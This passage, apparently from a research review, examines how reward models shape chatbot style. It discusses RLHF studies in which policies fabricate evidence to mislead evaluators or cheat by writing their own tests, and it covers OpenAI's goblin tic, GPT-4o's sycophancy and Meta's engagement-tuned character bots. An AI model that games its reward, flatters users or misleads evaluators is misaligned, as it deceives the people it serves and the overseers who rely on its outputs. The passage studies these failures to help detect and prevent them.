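The trained models fabricated more convincing evidence, such as statistics, to support wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test an evaluator wrote.

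In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) tried to reproduce the story result and found serious problems with it. The code cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of questions could not be answered from what remained, and the reward model did not receive the story at all. Under those conditions, a policy cannot learn to answer correctly, and the reward model can only score how good an argument sounds.

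Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full story, switched to a newer Llama model and let it reason before answering. With the general reward model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the stories short again and hid them from the reward model, but kept the newer Llama model and the reasoning step, accuracy stayed near chance and no longer fell as the reward rose. Access to the story therefore explains most of the learning, while the newer model or the reasoning step may explain why accuracy stopped falling.

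In a reply published with the forum version of *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, Wen's team argued that truncation is common in practice and that real evaluators don't have time to read long documents either. This is a reasonable defence of studying rewards that can't check the facts, but the original paper presented its set-up as standard practice and did not mention the truncation. The critics did not repeat the human evaluations or the programming runs, where the code had cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions. The 2024 results still suggest that a policy can learn to persuade when neither it nor its reward has access to the facts, but they provide little evidence of how often this happens in a well-built training run.

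### Whether style gains come with weaker reasoning

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a reward for style harms answers by adding one to a reward that otherwise works. As Qwen3-4B trained, one judge scored each reply against a rubric, and another added 0.5 whenever it detected a chosen feature, such as particular words or praise for the reply itself. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings. It never learned to exploit the other two bonuses, for blessings in an instruction-following task and for a fixed format in medical answers, perhaps because it rarely produced those features.

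The table shows the policies trained on instruction-following. Arena-Hard is a general chat test in which an LLM judge compares pairs of replies.

| Reward | Instruction-following test | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 31.7 | 10.3 |
| Rubric only | 33.3 | 8.5 |
| Rubric plus certain words | 27.3 | 9.5 |
| Rubric plus a fixed format | 27.3 | 7.0 |
| Rubric plus self-praise | 23.7 | 10.5 |

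Every style bonus left the policy worse at following instructions than before training. The self-praising policy did worst on that test but best on Arena-Hard, so a developer who relied on the chat comparison would have picked it. In medicine, training with the rubric alone raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. Adding a bonus for certain words reduced the final score to 44.4, and a bonus for blessings reduced it to 43.2, erasing most of the improvement. Self-praise brought it down to 36.1, below the starting point. These results are the most direct evidence that rewarding style can reduce quality, but they come from one small model and a large bonus, and differences of a point or two may be noise.

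A more realistic case comes from Mahmoud and colleagues' runs with the strong judge. Judges with the rubric preferred the trained policy's answers, while judges without it preferred the untrained model's. The trained answers were more complete, but less concise and less factually correct. The rubrics' criteria only added points, so an extra claim could raise the score but not lower it, even if the claim was false. The reward therefore encouraged longer answers with more claims, which left more room for error. The researchers describe this link as a correlation, and LLM judges assessed factual correctness.

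In other runs, a style spread without obvious harm. Every reply from Hahm and colleagues' policy included "AI", yet its answers improved. Bold text spread in Zhang and colleagues' DPO runs while accuracy on school maths rose. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Llama models picked up stock closings such as "Would you like additional information?", and an LLM judge rated their reward hacking as mild. These results show that a habit can spread without making answers worse, but not that the habit helped.

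Strong evidence from several teams, including tests with answer keys, shows that training against a weak judge can reduce correctness. There is less evidence that style causes this drop, and reasoning can fail without any change in style. One solution that fooled Wang's 7-billion-parameter judge correctly found that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. In the runs with the smallest judge, a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, the wrong answers that fooled it were about as long as the others, averaging 186 tokens compared with 183.

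## Deployed chatbots: OpenAI's investigations and the public leaderboard

In most of these experiments, researchers chose the reward, and in some they also deliberately introduced the habit. A company that trains a chatbot for hundreds of millions of people combines many rewards, and a habit can spread through several versions of the chatbot before anyone connects it to a particular reward. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces one such habit, ChatGPT's growing use of the word "goblin", to the reward for a single optional personality.

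### Goblins and the Nerdy personality

In November 2025, users complained that the new GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked colleagues to include both words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" had risen 52%. The increases did not seem especially alarming at the time. A few months later, staff and users noticed a bigger increase with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI investigated again.

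The second analysis found that the mentions clustered in responses using "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Each personality added a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation), and Nerdy's instructed the model to be an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so its responses averaged about 78 times as many mentions as responses without it.

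A prompt that asks for playful language will produce some uses of "goblin" by itself, so that gap alone does not show that training was the cause. OpenAI suspected training because the word had become more common from one model to the next.

### Comparing rollouts from the same task

OpenAI's researchers used Codex, the company's coding agent, to help compare reinforcement learning rollouts that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with rollouts from the same task that did not. They looked at how each reward signal had scored the two groups. The signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the rollouts with those words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

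Comparing rollouts within a task controls for differences in reward between tasks. If fantasy stories earn higher rewards than tax answers, mentions of goblins will correlate with higher reward across the whole training set, even if mentioning them never raises a reply's reward. GRPO also compares replies to the same prompt, so this kind of audit measures roughly the reward gap that drives training.

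The comparison doesn't establish that the reward favoured the word itself. Replies with goblins may have been more playful throughout, which the reward was meant to encourage. OpenAI concluded that it had unknowingly given particularly high rewards to metaphors with creatures. Researchers could check whether the word itself mattered with the test that Zhang and colleagues used for bold text, by replacing only "goblin" with "problem" in a reply and scoring both versions. The habit would spread in either case, but if the reward was for a playful tone, other playful tics would probably spread with it. The 76.2% figure also ignores the size of the difference, so a dataset with a tiny gap counts as much as one with a large gap.

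### Spread to conversations without the personality

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only to rollouts with the Nerdy prompt, yet the model also mentioned goblins without it. To find out why, the researchers counted goblin mentions during training with and without the prompt, and the two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. The theory predicts this carryover. If training raised a rare word's odds by the same factor everywhere, we would expect its rate to grow by the same proportion with and without the prompt.

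Two rates can grow in proportion and still be very different. For example, if "goblin" went from 1% to 10% of Nerdy replies, the same tenfold rise might take it from 0.01% to 0.1% of other replies, where few users would notice it.

The goblin case inspired a controlled test in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to mention goblins under one system prompt, then counted mentions under others. The models learned by imitating example replies, not through reinforcement learning. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", a Llama model mentioned goblins in 60.1% of replies under that prompt and 50.5% under the others. When the training prompt described a playful mentor, the habit was mostly limited to that prompt, where the rate was 61.9 percentage points higher than under the others.

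Zhao and colleagues explain the difference by how close each prompt is to the model's default persona, the helpful assistant it plays when it has no special instructions. They measured closeness by comparing the model's internal activations under the two prompts. Across 15 prompts and four habits, greater distance from the default went with a narrower spread, with an average correlation of 0.72 for a Qwen model and 0.59 for Llama.

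Nerdy was also a playful mentor, so by this account its mentions of goblins should have stayed mostly within that personality. They may have done so if the change is measured in percentage points. Zhao and colleagues subtract one rate from another, while OpenAI compared proportional increases, so the tenfold rise in the example would count as narrow by the first measure and broad by the second.

Earlier training may also affect how widely a habit spreads. Zhao and colleagues trained a model to mention goblins with no system prompt, then trained it to be sycophantic under other prompts. The sycophancy spread more widely than it did without the goblin training, narrowing the gap between the training prompt and the rest from 20.7 points to 7.4. Commercial chatbots go through many stages of training, which could make habits harder to confine.

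Zhao and colleagues also tried to confine the goblins to the training prompt by adding a KL penalty that applies only to the model's replies under the default prompt. Llama's goblin rate under other prompts fell from 50.5% to 6.1%, while its rate under the training prompt rose slightly, to 64.0%.

They then tried a similar penalty in reinforcement learning, on coding problems where the policy could cheat by writing its own test. With ordinary GRPO, the policy cheated in 49.8% of replies under the training prompt. The new penalty reduced this to 0.2%. Accuracy was 44.2%, compared with 45.4% for ordinary GRPO and 38.0% before training. A standard KL penalty of the same weight also stopped the cheating, but accuracy reached only 40.7%. These accuracy figures varied by several points between runs. Also, only the training grader rewarded this exploit, whereas a playful tone may please users and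 be harder to separate from useful behaviour.

### A loop through reused training data

A habit can also return through later training data. OpenAI uses some rollouts as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate replies. If playful rollouts earn high rewards and some of them mention goblins, the examples will mention goblins too. A model trained on them mentions goblins more often, and its own rollouts can then supply the next set of examples.

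A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as similar tics, although most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

Under the reweighting formula, such a loop could make a feature common even if its reward bonus is modest. A bonus of twice β multiplies a feature's odds by 7.4. If each round of training starts from the previous round's model, a word that appears in 0.1% of replies reaches 0.7% after one round, 5% after two and 29% after three. The KL penalty does little to stop this because its reference point moves each round, as it does in Zhang and colleagues' rounds of DPO. OpenAI did not report how much of the real increase came from reused data.

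### The fixes and later models

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. It also removed the reward signal that favoured goblins and filtered examples with creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned goblins less often after the retirement, but this isn't evidence that the model had changed, because the prompt that had produced most of the mentions was no longer in its conversations.

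GPT-5.5 had started training before the researchers found the cause. It never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, so the habit had clearly persisted without the prompt. It is unclear whether GPT-5.5 learned the habit from old examples, the same reward, or both.

OpenAI's staff noticed the goblins as soon as they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, so the company added an instruction to Codex's prompt. It forbids talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless it is "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) posted the text on his blog. According to TidBITS's *ChatGPT’s Goblin Obsession Evades OpenAI’s Fixes* (2026), which quotes the news site Ars Technica, the ban appears twice in more than 3,500 words of instructions. It covers animals in general, which makes the model less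 likely to start overusing another creature. But the instruction affects the model only while it is in the prompt, and OpenAI published a command that lets Codex users remove it.

Some outside evidence supports OpenAI's account. Arena, the public voting site, plotted creature words in replies from successive GPT models and confirmed the pattern in its own traffic, where no instruction suppressed them. The forum post *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* quotes this finding, but its author also ran a small test, asking five GPT models ten times each, with no system prompt, what they would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure. The 50 replies contained only two mentions of goblins, and the author took the results as evidence against an artifact of training on human feedback.

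The test was too small to support that conclusion. A word that appears in 2% of a model's replies has an 82% chance of being absent from ten of them. Some of the prompts also did not test the habit that staff had noticed in GPT-5.5, which was using goblins as metaphors. When asked for a favourite word that starts with "g" and ends with "n", GPT-5.2 answered "goblin" eight times out of ten and GPT-5.5 never did.

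OpenAI's account stops at GPT-5.5, so it doesn't show whether later models trained on the cleaned data lost the habit. OpenAI could check this before a launch by replaying past conversations with a new model to see how it would respond, a method described in its *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that, in a study of GPT-5.4, the method predicted the direction of change 92% of the time for categories whose real rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

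OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) uses such a simulation to forecast absolute rates of unsafe content for GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship model of July 2026. The forecast includes about 8.6 violations of the harassment policy per 100,000 conversation turns. A text search would be enough to count mentions of goblins in the same replies. A new tic would be harder to catch because someone would first have to think of searching for it.

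### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

A year before the goblin report, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it was too sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

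The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also believes the clicks probably worsened sycophancy because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. Meta also found that thumbs-up data favoured flattery. Memory seemed to worsen sycophancy in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

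Small changes in weighting can reverse what a combined reward encourages. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering reply 0.2 below a frank one, while the click signal scores it 0.5 above. With weights of 80% and 20%, the flattering reply scores 0.06 lower overall. At 70% and 30%, it scores 0.01 higher, so training starts to favour it. OpenAI did not publish its weights.

Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The combined model also did well on offline tests of maths, coding, chat and personality, among other subjects, but none of the tests required for a launch tracked sycophancy. A trial with a small number of users suggested that people liked the model, but it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of feedback that the new reward used. If flattery earns thumbs-up clicks, it improves both the training reward and the trial results,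 so the trial was not an independent check.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Their concerns were mostly about tone and style, and nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy. The company gave more weight to the positive user results and launched the model, a decision it later called wrong.

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April 2025. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

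OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its launch process and promised to let personality problems block a launch, even when user trials look good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, offer some early versions to volunteers and announce even subtle updates. These procedural commitments would make it easier to stop a flattering model from reaching users, but they don't remove the incentive to flatter from the reward.

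### What a company's own account can establish

Both reports concern habits that reached real users at a scale no laboratory experiment can match. OpenAI could also examine the training process, which matters most in the goblin case. An outsider could have counted the word "goblin" in ChatGPT's replies, but only OpenAI could see how each reward had scored the rollouts.

The company also decides which figures to publish. OpenAI says that mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% but doesn't give the starting rate. The increase could have been from four to 11 mentions per 100,000 replies, or from four to 11 per hundred. The sycophancy report gives no rate for flattering replies, before or after the update.

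Neither report describes a control group, such as GPT-5.4 trained without the Nerdy reward or the GPT-4o update without the click signal. The evidence that the reward caused the goblin habit is still fairly strong, because the reward favoured the words and the words spread as training went on. For sycophancy, OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. It made several changes at once and did not report their separate effects. Both reports also cover only problems that people noticed, so they provide little evidence of how common such habits are.

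### Style control on a public leaderboard

Arena collects votes on chatbots from many companies, so it can compare their styles without relying on any one developer's account. It turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry formula, which developers also use for reward models, but it gives each chatbot a single score instead of scoring every reply.

Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added terms for style to this calculation. With length as the only style feature, the model becomes

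P(A beats B) = σ(strength_A − strength_B + γ × length difference)

length difference = (tokens in A's reply − tokens in B's reply) / (tokens in both replies)

The division makes the difference proportional, so 20 extra tokens count for much more between replies of 40 and 20 tokens than between replies of 520 and 500. The coefficient γ measures how strongly voters lean towards the longer reply, and the regression estimates it along with the strengths. The full version has similar terms for the numbers of Markdown headings, bold passages and lists.

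Suppose chatbot A beats chatbot B in 60% of votes, a lead of 0.41 in log-odds, and its replies are always three times as long. The length difference is then 0.5. If γ is also 0.5, length accounts for 0.25 of the lead. The remaining 0.16 corresponds to a win rate of 54% at equal length.

Length had the largest effect, and the formatting features mattered much less. GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, both smaller models, fell below most of the leading models after the correction. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place.

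The correction can go too far because reply lengths weren't assigned at random. For example, Li and colleagues note that working through a reasoning problem step by step may make a reply both longer and better. The regression could then attribute some of that improvement to length and give a chatbot that reasons well too low a score. They planned randomised trials to separate the effects of length and reasoning.

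The original features also left out tone. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues extended the method to emojis and the emotional tone of replies. Arena cautions that this version is still observational, since a positive tone may be correlated with better answers.

OpenAI corrects for length more crudely in its tests of medical answers. For the HealthBench scores in the GPT-5.6 system card, it subtracts 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and adds points for shorter answers. Of the eight models compared, GPT-5.1 had the highest raw score (64.2), with answers averaging 4,222 characters, but the lowest adjusted score (50.9). A fixed penalty is simple and predictable, but it deducts as much for a useful warning as for padding of the same length.

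### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, a dispute over Meta's Llama 4 Maverick showed how much a leaderboard result can depend on tuning a model to voters' preferences. Meta's launch announcement, which Willison reproduced, advertised a score of 1417 on Arena, then called LMArena. It attributed the score to an "experimental chat version", which was not the version Meta released for download.

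The experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 ranked second. It ranked fifth with style control, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). LMArena then tested the released version, which ranked 32nd as of 12 April.

LMArena published more than 2,000 contests involving the experimental version, including the prompts, replies and votes. The Decoder found that the experimental version's replies were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. LMArena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that this was a customised model optimised for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025). The site changed its policies and, according to AiNews, apologised.

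Meta said it often tried several variants of a model, and that this one had been "optimized for conversationality". Its head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied a separate allegation that Meta had trained on test questions. He attributed the uneven quality users were seeing to services that had not yet set up the new models properly. That might explain poor answers in the first few days, but not the use of a different version on the leaderboard. Meta had disclosed that the version was experimental, but a reader who saw only the ranking could easily have assumed it applied to the model they could download.

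Style control lowered the experimental version's rank by three places, while replacing it with the released version lowered the rank by 30. Length and Markdown therefore seem to explain only part of the experimental version's advantage, although ranks exaggerate some differences because many models had nearly equal scores. Emojis and tone, which style control did not adjust for, may explain some of the rest. The experimental version may also have given better answers in conversation.

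The released model was more competitive on other tests. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks it 15th of 101 models on a capabilities index at the time of its release. The two lists cover different models, so the ranks are only roughly comparable, but the model's 32nd place on Arena probably reflects voters' preferences as well as its capabilities.

If a developer tries several variants and submits the one that voters like best, it is applying best-of-N selection to whole chatbots. The winner will tend to have more of whatever voters overvalue, even if no variant was trained with a reward model.

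## Deployed chatbots: Meta's record of fifteen model versions

OpenAI investigated the goblin problem and GPT-4o's flattery after both had reached users. Meta kept a longer record of a different kind of chatbot, which plays characters that people create and share on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* follows 15 versions of the model behind these characters, seven from before the public launch in July 2024 and eight from the following eight months. For many versions, it reports counts of stylistic habits and the result of a live test with users. Meta (2024) said in an August 2026 update to its launch announcement that people can no longer create or edit characters, but existing characters remain active on newer models.

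### How each version trains the next

Meta uses conversations with each version to develop the next. It filters them for privacy and safety, takes a varied sample, and shows annotators a character's description, the conversation so far and two possible replies. The annotators rank the replies by how engaging they are. They also flag "templated" replies, which repeat a phrase or pattern from other replies.

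Meta trains two kinds of reward model on the rankings. One scores a single reply and supplies the reward for reinforcement learning. The other compares two replies and picks the better one, and Meta uses it only for evaluation. Smaller models predict what users will do next, such as giving a thumbs-up or continuing the conversation within ten minutes.

The chatbot starts from Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters. For each sampled conversation, Meta generates several replies and keeps the highest-scoring one if it clears a threshold. This *rejection sampling* is best-of-N selection used to produce training examples rather than answers for users. Meta trains the chatbot to imitate these replies, runs a short round of DPO to fix urgent safety and style problems, and finishes with reinforcement learning. For the last stage, Meta first used an online form of DPO and later switched to GRPO.

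The reward models went out of date quickly. A model whose newest training data came from October 2024 matched annotators' choices on 64.4% of that month's interactive-chat comparisons, but on only 51.0% of November's, barely better than chance. Meta retrained its reward models as new batches arrived, but each new policy could still write replies unlike any in the reward model's training data. Gao and colleagues attributed most of the fall in quality in their experiments to this problem.

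### Tracking an artifact through the data and the model

Meta's process for controlling stylistic artifacts has five steps:

1. Define the features to measure. Most depend only on the reply, but a definition can also refer to the conversation before it.
2. Compare how often the feature appears in chosen and in rejected replies in the preference data.
3. Make the same comparison between the replies that rejection sampling accepts and those it discards.
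4. Count the feature in the chatbot's own replies after fine-tuning, after DPO and after reinforcement learning, to find the stage that changed it.
5. Revise the list of features as the chatbot develops new habits.

The third step can reveal a bias that the second misses. Suppose emojis appear in 30% of both chosen and rejected replies, and in 45% of accepted samples but only 25% of discarded ones. The annotators show no preference for emojis, yet samples with emojis tend to score higher in selection, so fine-tuning on the accepted samples would teach the model to use them more. This mismatch is plausible because Bharadwaj and colleagues found reward models that favoured long answers more than their training labels could explain.

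Meta also generates alternative replies for annotators to compare and, before training, drops pairs that differ too much in length or emoji count. This stops the reward model from learning a preference for emojis from those pairs, but it can't correct a preference the model already has. If both replies in every pair contained the same number of emojis, the training loss would be the same no matter how much the reward model added to a reply's score for each emoji. The policy could later write replies whose emoji counts differ by more than the filter had allowed.

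Meta never reports training a version without this process, so its effect on the finished chatbots is unknown. The process does sound sensible, and most of it takes little effort because a program can count emojis and phrases.

### The A/B tests and the failure of version 12

To test a new version, Meta typically gives it 10% of traffic for seven days and compares it with the current version on another 10%, assigning users at random. *Breadth* is the average share of days on which a user uses the chatbot. *Depth* is the average amount of use, such as messages sent, among people who use the chatbot at all.

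The table also gives reward-model win rates, which measure how often the reward model scores the new version's reply above the old one's. Internal traffic comes from staff, contractors and specialists who chat with the model to test it. An asterisk marks a change whose 95% confidence interval includes zero.

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, internal traffic | Win rate, user traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
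| 8 | −0.4%* | +3.5%* | 49.7% | 52.2% |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4%* | 59.4% | 53.6% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 65.8% | 63.7% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 63.7% | 66.5% |
| 12 | +0.1%* | −2.9% | 43.7% | 70.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 57.3% | 58.8% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 57.3% | 68.1% |
| 15 | +0.4%* | +5.0% | 50.3% | 55.7% |

Version 12 had the highest win rate on user traffic and the lowest on internal traffic, and it was the only version that reduced depth. Meta's researchers concluded that reinforcement learning had overfitted the reward model, pushing the policy towards replies that the model could not score reliably. Gao and colleagues' curves also showed the proxy score rising while the gold score fell, but in Meta's case the outside measure came from live users. The second reward model, which evaluates both replies together, did not reveal the problem. It preferred version 12 in 66.8% of comparisons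 on user traffic, perhaps because both models were trained on the same rankings.

The researchers then adopted a limit on the win rate. They aim for about 60%, try to stay below 65%, and treat a wide gap between internal and user traffic as a warning. The evidence for the 65% figure is thin. Version 11 exceeded it on user traffic and was one of the most successful releases. Version 14 had the largest gain in breadth and reached 68.1% after Meta had adopted the limit, although *CharacterFlywheel* describes versions 13 to 15 as staying within the limit.

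The gap between the two win rates looks more useful, since it was 27 points for version 12 and no more than 11 for any other version. But this is only one failure, and a fairly mild one, as the confidence interval for depth runs from −5.6% to −0.2%.

It is also unclear how much emojis contributed to the failure. The researchers report a spike in emoji use in versions 11 and 12, which they countered by changing the annotation guidelines and the data mix. Their version-by-version figures don't show the spike. Emojis appeared in 20.2% of version 10's replies, 15.9% of version 11's and 16.7% of version 12's. The figures end at version 12, so they don't show the later correction either. Different prompts may explain the discrepancy. Even if the spike occurred, version 11 shared it and still raised depth by 18.2%, so emojis alone are unlikely to have caused the failure.

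Random assignment makes these tests good evidence that users responded to the new versions, but each version changed several things at once. Version 9, for example, could draw pictures on request, and Meta credits that feature with a 1.7% gain in breadth, equal to the version's whole gain. The summary also slightly overstates the results, reporting gains in both breadth and depth for seven of the eight versions when the figures show them for six. Four of those six had statistically clear gains on both measures.

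### Emojis that the reward model could not see

Meta's team tested whether the reward model was causing emoji use to grow, as developers often assume when a habit grows during training. They deleted every emoji from the text before the reward model scored it, so that two replies differing only in emojis would get the same score. The average number of emojis still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning.

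The researchers attribute the rise to conversation history. A language model tends to continue in the style of the text before it, so a character that has already used emojis is likely to use more. They conclude that a policy can pick up and amplify a habit from its training prompts, even when the reward model cannot detect it.

Imitation explains why a reply contains emojis, but it doesn't fully explain why the number grew, because the model could already imitate the history when training began. Both of Meta's reinforcement learning methods also compare replies to the same conversation, so the history alone cannot make one reply score higher than another.

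The missing pressure may come from the wording around the emojis. Deleting the emoji from "OMG, congratulations!" leaves an excited sentence, so a reward model that gives excited wording higher scores will still tend to score replies that originally had emojis higher. The same thing happened in the earlier breakdown of an emoji's growth, where emojis kept spreading after the reward for the emoji itself had gone.

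The two explanations are compatible. Suppose a reward for excitement triples the odds of an emoji. In a chat full of emojis, where 20% of replies would have contained one anyway, the share rises to 43%. In a chat without them, it rises only from 1% to 3%. The reward would then cause the increase, and the chat history would determine where it is largest. Meta could have tested this by repeating the run with emojis deleted from the earlier turns that the policy reads, but it reports no such run.

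There is independent evidence that chatbots rely too much on their own earlier replies. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 write replies within 150 real conversations. An LLM judge found that 104 of the 729 replies (14.3%) wrongly carried something over from an earlier answer. Most of these ignored a new instruction, reused faulty code or repeated an invented fact. Only six carried over verbose reasoning or a stylistic habit.

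Huang and colleagues also found that replacing each earlier answer with a one-sentence summary cut the median length of new replies by about 25% across four models, and an LLM judge often rated the new replies at least as highly. Models apparently write longer answers when the conversation history contains long ones. These tests involved no training, so they support the part of Meta's explanation about imitation but not the part about amplification.

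### Cleaning the prompts

Conversation history may play a larger role in Meta's training method than it would elsewhere. Each reinforcement learning prompt is a conversation up to a fixed point, and the policy writes only the next reply. Previous versions of the chatbot wrote the character's earlier lines, so a habit that one version acquires can enter the history that its successor imitates, much as OpenAI's reused rollouts could pass on goblins.

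Using older conversations would weaken this loop but also reduce engagement. In an A/B test of two models that differed only in their training prompts, the one trained on the latest version's traffic had 10.6% more engagement depth and 1.6% more breadth than the one trained on earlier traffic.

Meta's chatbot overused "OMG" (4.14%), "LOL" (3.3%), "mind blown" (3.2%) and stock refusals, and its Markdown was often broken. The team wrote a linter, a program that finds such patterns by fixed rules, and used it to remove or reduce repetitive phrases and make formatting consistent in both the fine-tuning examples and the prompts for reinforcement learning. Repetitive phrases then fell by 60% in live traffic.

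That is a large improvement in real use, but it doesn't confirm the explanation based on history. Meta changed the fine-tuning examples and the earlier turns together, and cleaner examples would reduce the phrases even if earlier turns had no influence.

The choice of prompts can also introduce bias. Meta wanted to train on conversations that the chatbot handled badly, but selecting those where its replies had low average scores produced four times too many role-playing and romantic chats, because the reward model gave systematically lower scores in longer conversations. The Bradley-Terry loss leaves the general level of the scores in each conversation arbitrary, so Meta now prefers conversations where the scores of different replies vary widely.

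Some faults did come from the reward model. It favoured English replies to people writing in Hindi, and the chatbot often answered them in English. After Meta added corrective preference pairs and new fine-tuning examples, the failure rate on a difficult test set fell from 75% to 1.5%. On a broader measure, version 15 matched the user's language in only 86% of Hindi chats, up from 62% for version 13.

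### Thumbs-up and hearts as a reward

Users' reactions might seem a better guide than annotators' rankings, since users are the people a chatbot is supposed to please. Meta's models for predicting a thumbs-up and a continued conversation did largely agree with the main reward model about which versions were better. The researchers nevertheless found four biases that made such signals unsafe to optimise directly:

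- Users seldom reward a clarifying question. They wait for the final answer, so the predicted thumbs-up favours a long answer over a question that would have made it more accurate.
- Many thumbs-ups come at the end of a conversation, amid thanks and good wishes, which makes flattery and farewells look valuable. The researchers compare this to the sycophancy that led OpenAI to withdraw its GPT-4o update.
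- Some activities attract a much higher proportion of positive reactions than others. A model can predict reactions well by recognising romantic role-play or a request for a picture, without judging the reply.
- A user who was already happy or annoyed before the latest reply tends to react accordingly, so the model learns to read the earlier mood.

The first two biases directly affect which of several replies scores highest. The other two should matter less in GRPO, because the activity and the earlier mood are the same for every reply in a group. These two biases can still distort rejection sampling, where one threshold applies to all conversations and could accept more examples from cheerful chats than from difficult ones.

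The researchers cite version 12's failure alongside these biases as a reason to keep user signals out of reinforcement learning, which suggests that version 12's reward included such signals. They chose to use the thumbs-up and continuation predictions as extra scores when ranking replies for rejection sampling. This limits the damage because rejection sampling can only select replies that an existing model has already written. Repeating the process over many versions could still build up a stylistic bias, as happened with bold text in Zhang and colleagues' three rounds of DPO.

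*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured the farewell problem on another Meta product, the Meta AI assistant. Users can mark a reply with a heart, which they do about once per 1,000 replies. The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts. Across ten chatbots that had not trained on this reward model, its average score correlated at 0.95 with changes in the real rate of hearts.

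They then trained three versions of a Llama model, giving this reward a different weight in each and keeping the rewards for helpfulness and safety fixed. They tested each version on about a million live prompts.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts | Replies containing "bye" | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | 0.72% | baseline |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
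| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart, because people often give one as they leave. The policy learned to prompt farewells, and in one example it answered a greeting by saying how nice the chat had been and wishing the user a wonderful day. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. For every 100,000 replies, the most heavily trained version gained about 28 hearts and wrote about 2,100 more replies containing "bye".

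This is stronger evidence than a list of suspected biases, because real users supplied the reactions and the three versions differed only in the weight on hearts. The helpfulness figures are weaker evidence because they come from a reward model. The experiment also shows that a correlation of 0.95 guarantees little once training starts to exploit the score. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when a reply also scores well for helpfulness, but they did not test this. Rewarding continued conversation would avoid the farewells, but it might encourage the chatbot to end every reply with a question, even when the user wants to leave.

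Written praise has problems too. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, searched two public collections of chat logs for messages in which users praised or criticised the previous reply. Prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and when the researchers read them, they found that users tended to praise a chatbot for complying with an improper request. In LMSYS, a collection from a site where people test chatbots, the praised prompts were the worst written, and many were attempts to get round the safety rules. In WildChat, which reflects everyday use, they were the best written, so the bias depends on who is giving the feedback. These differences are small and rest on automatic labels, which agreed with human ones on only 55% of messages in the researchers' harder test.

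### Engagement, accuracy and what users gain

Engagement is also a proxy. Breadth and depth count a visit the same whether someone returns to a character for comfort or for flattery. A seven-day test is too short to show whether a new habit becomes tiresome. Meta tracked some other qualities, with partly encouraging results. The share of replies that broke a character's instructions, as judged by an LLM, fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8.

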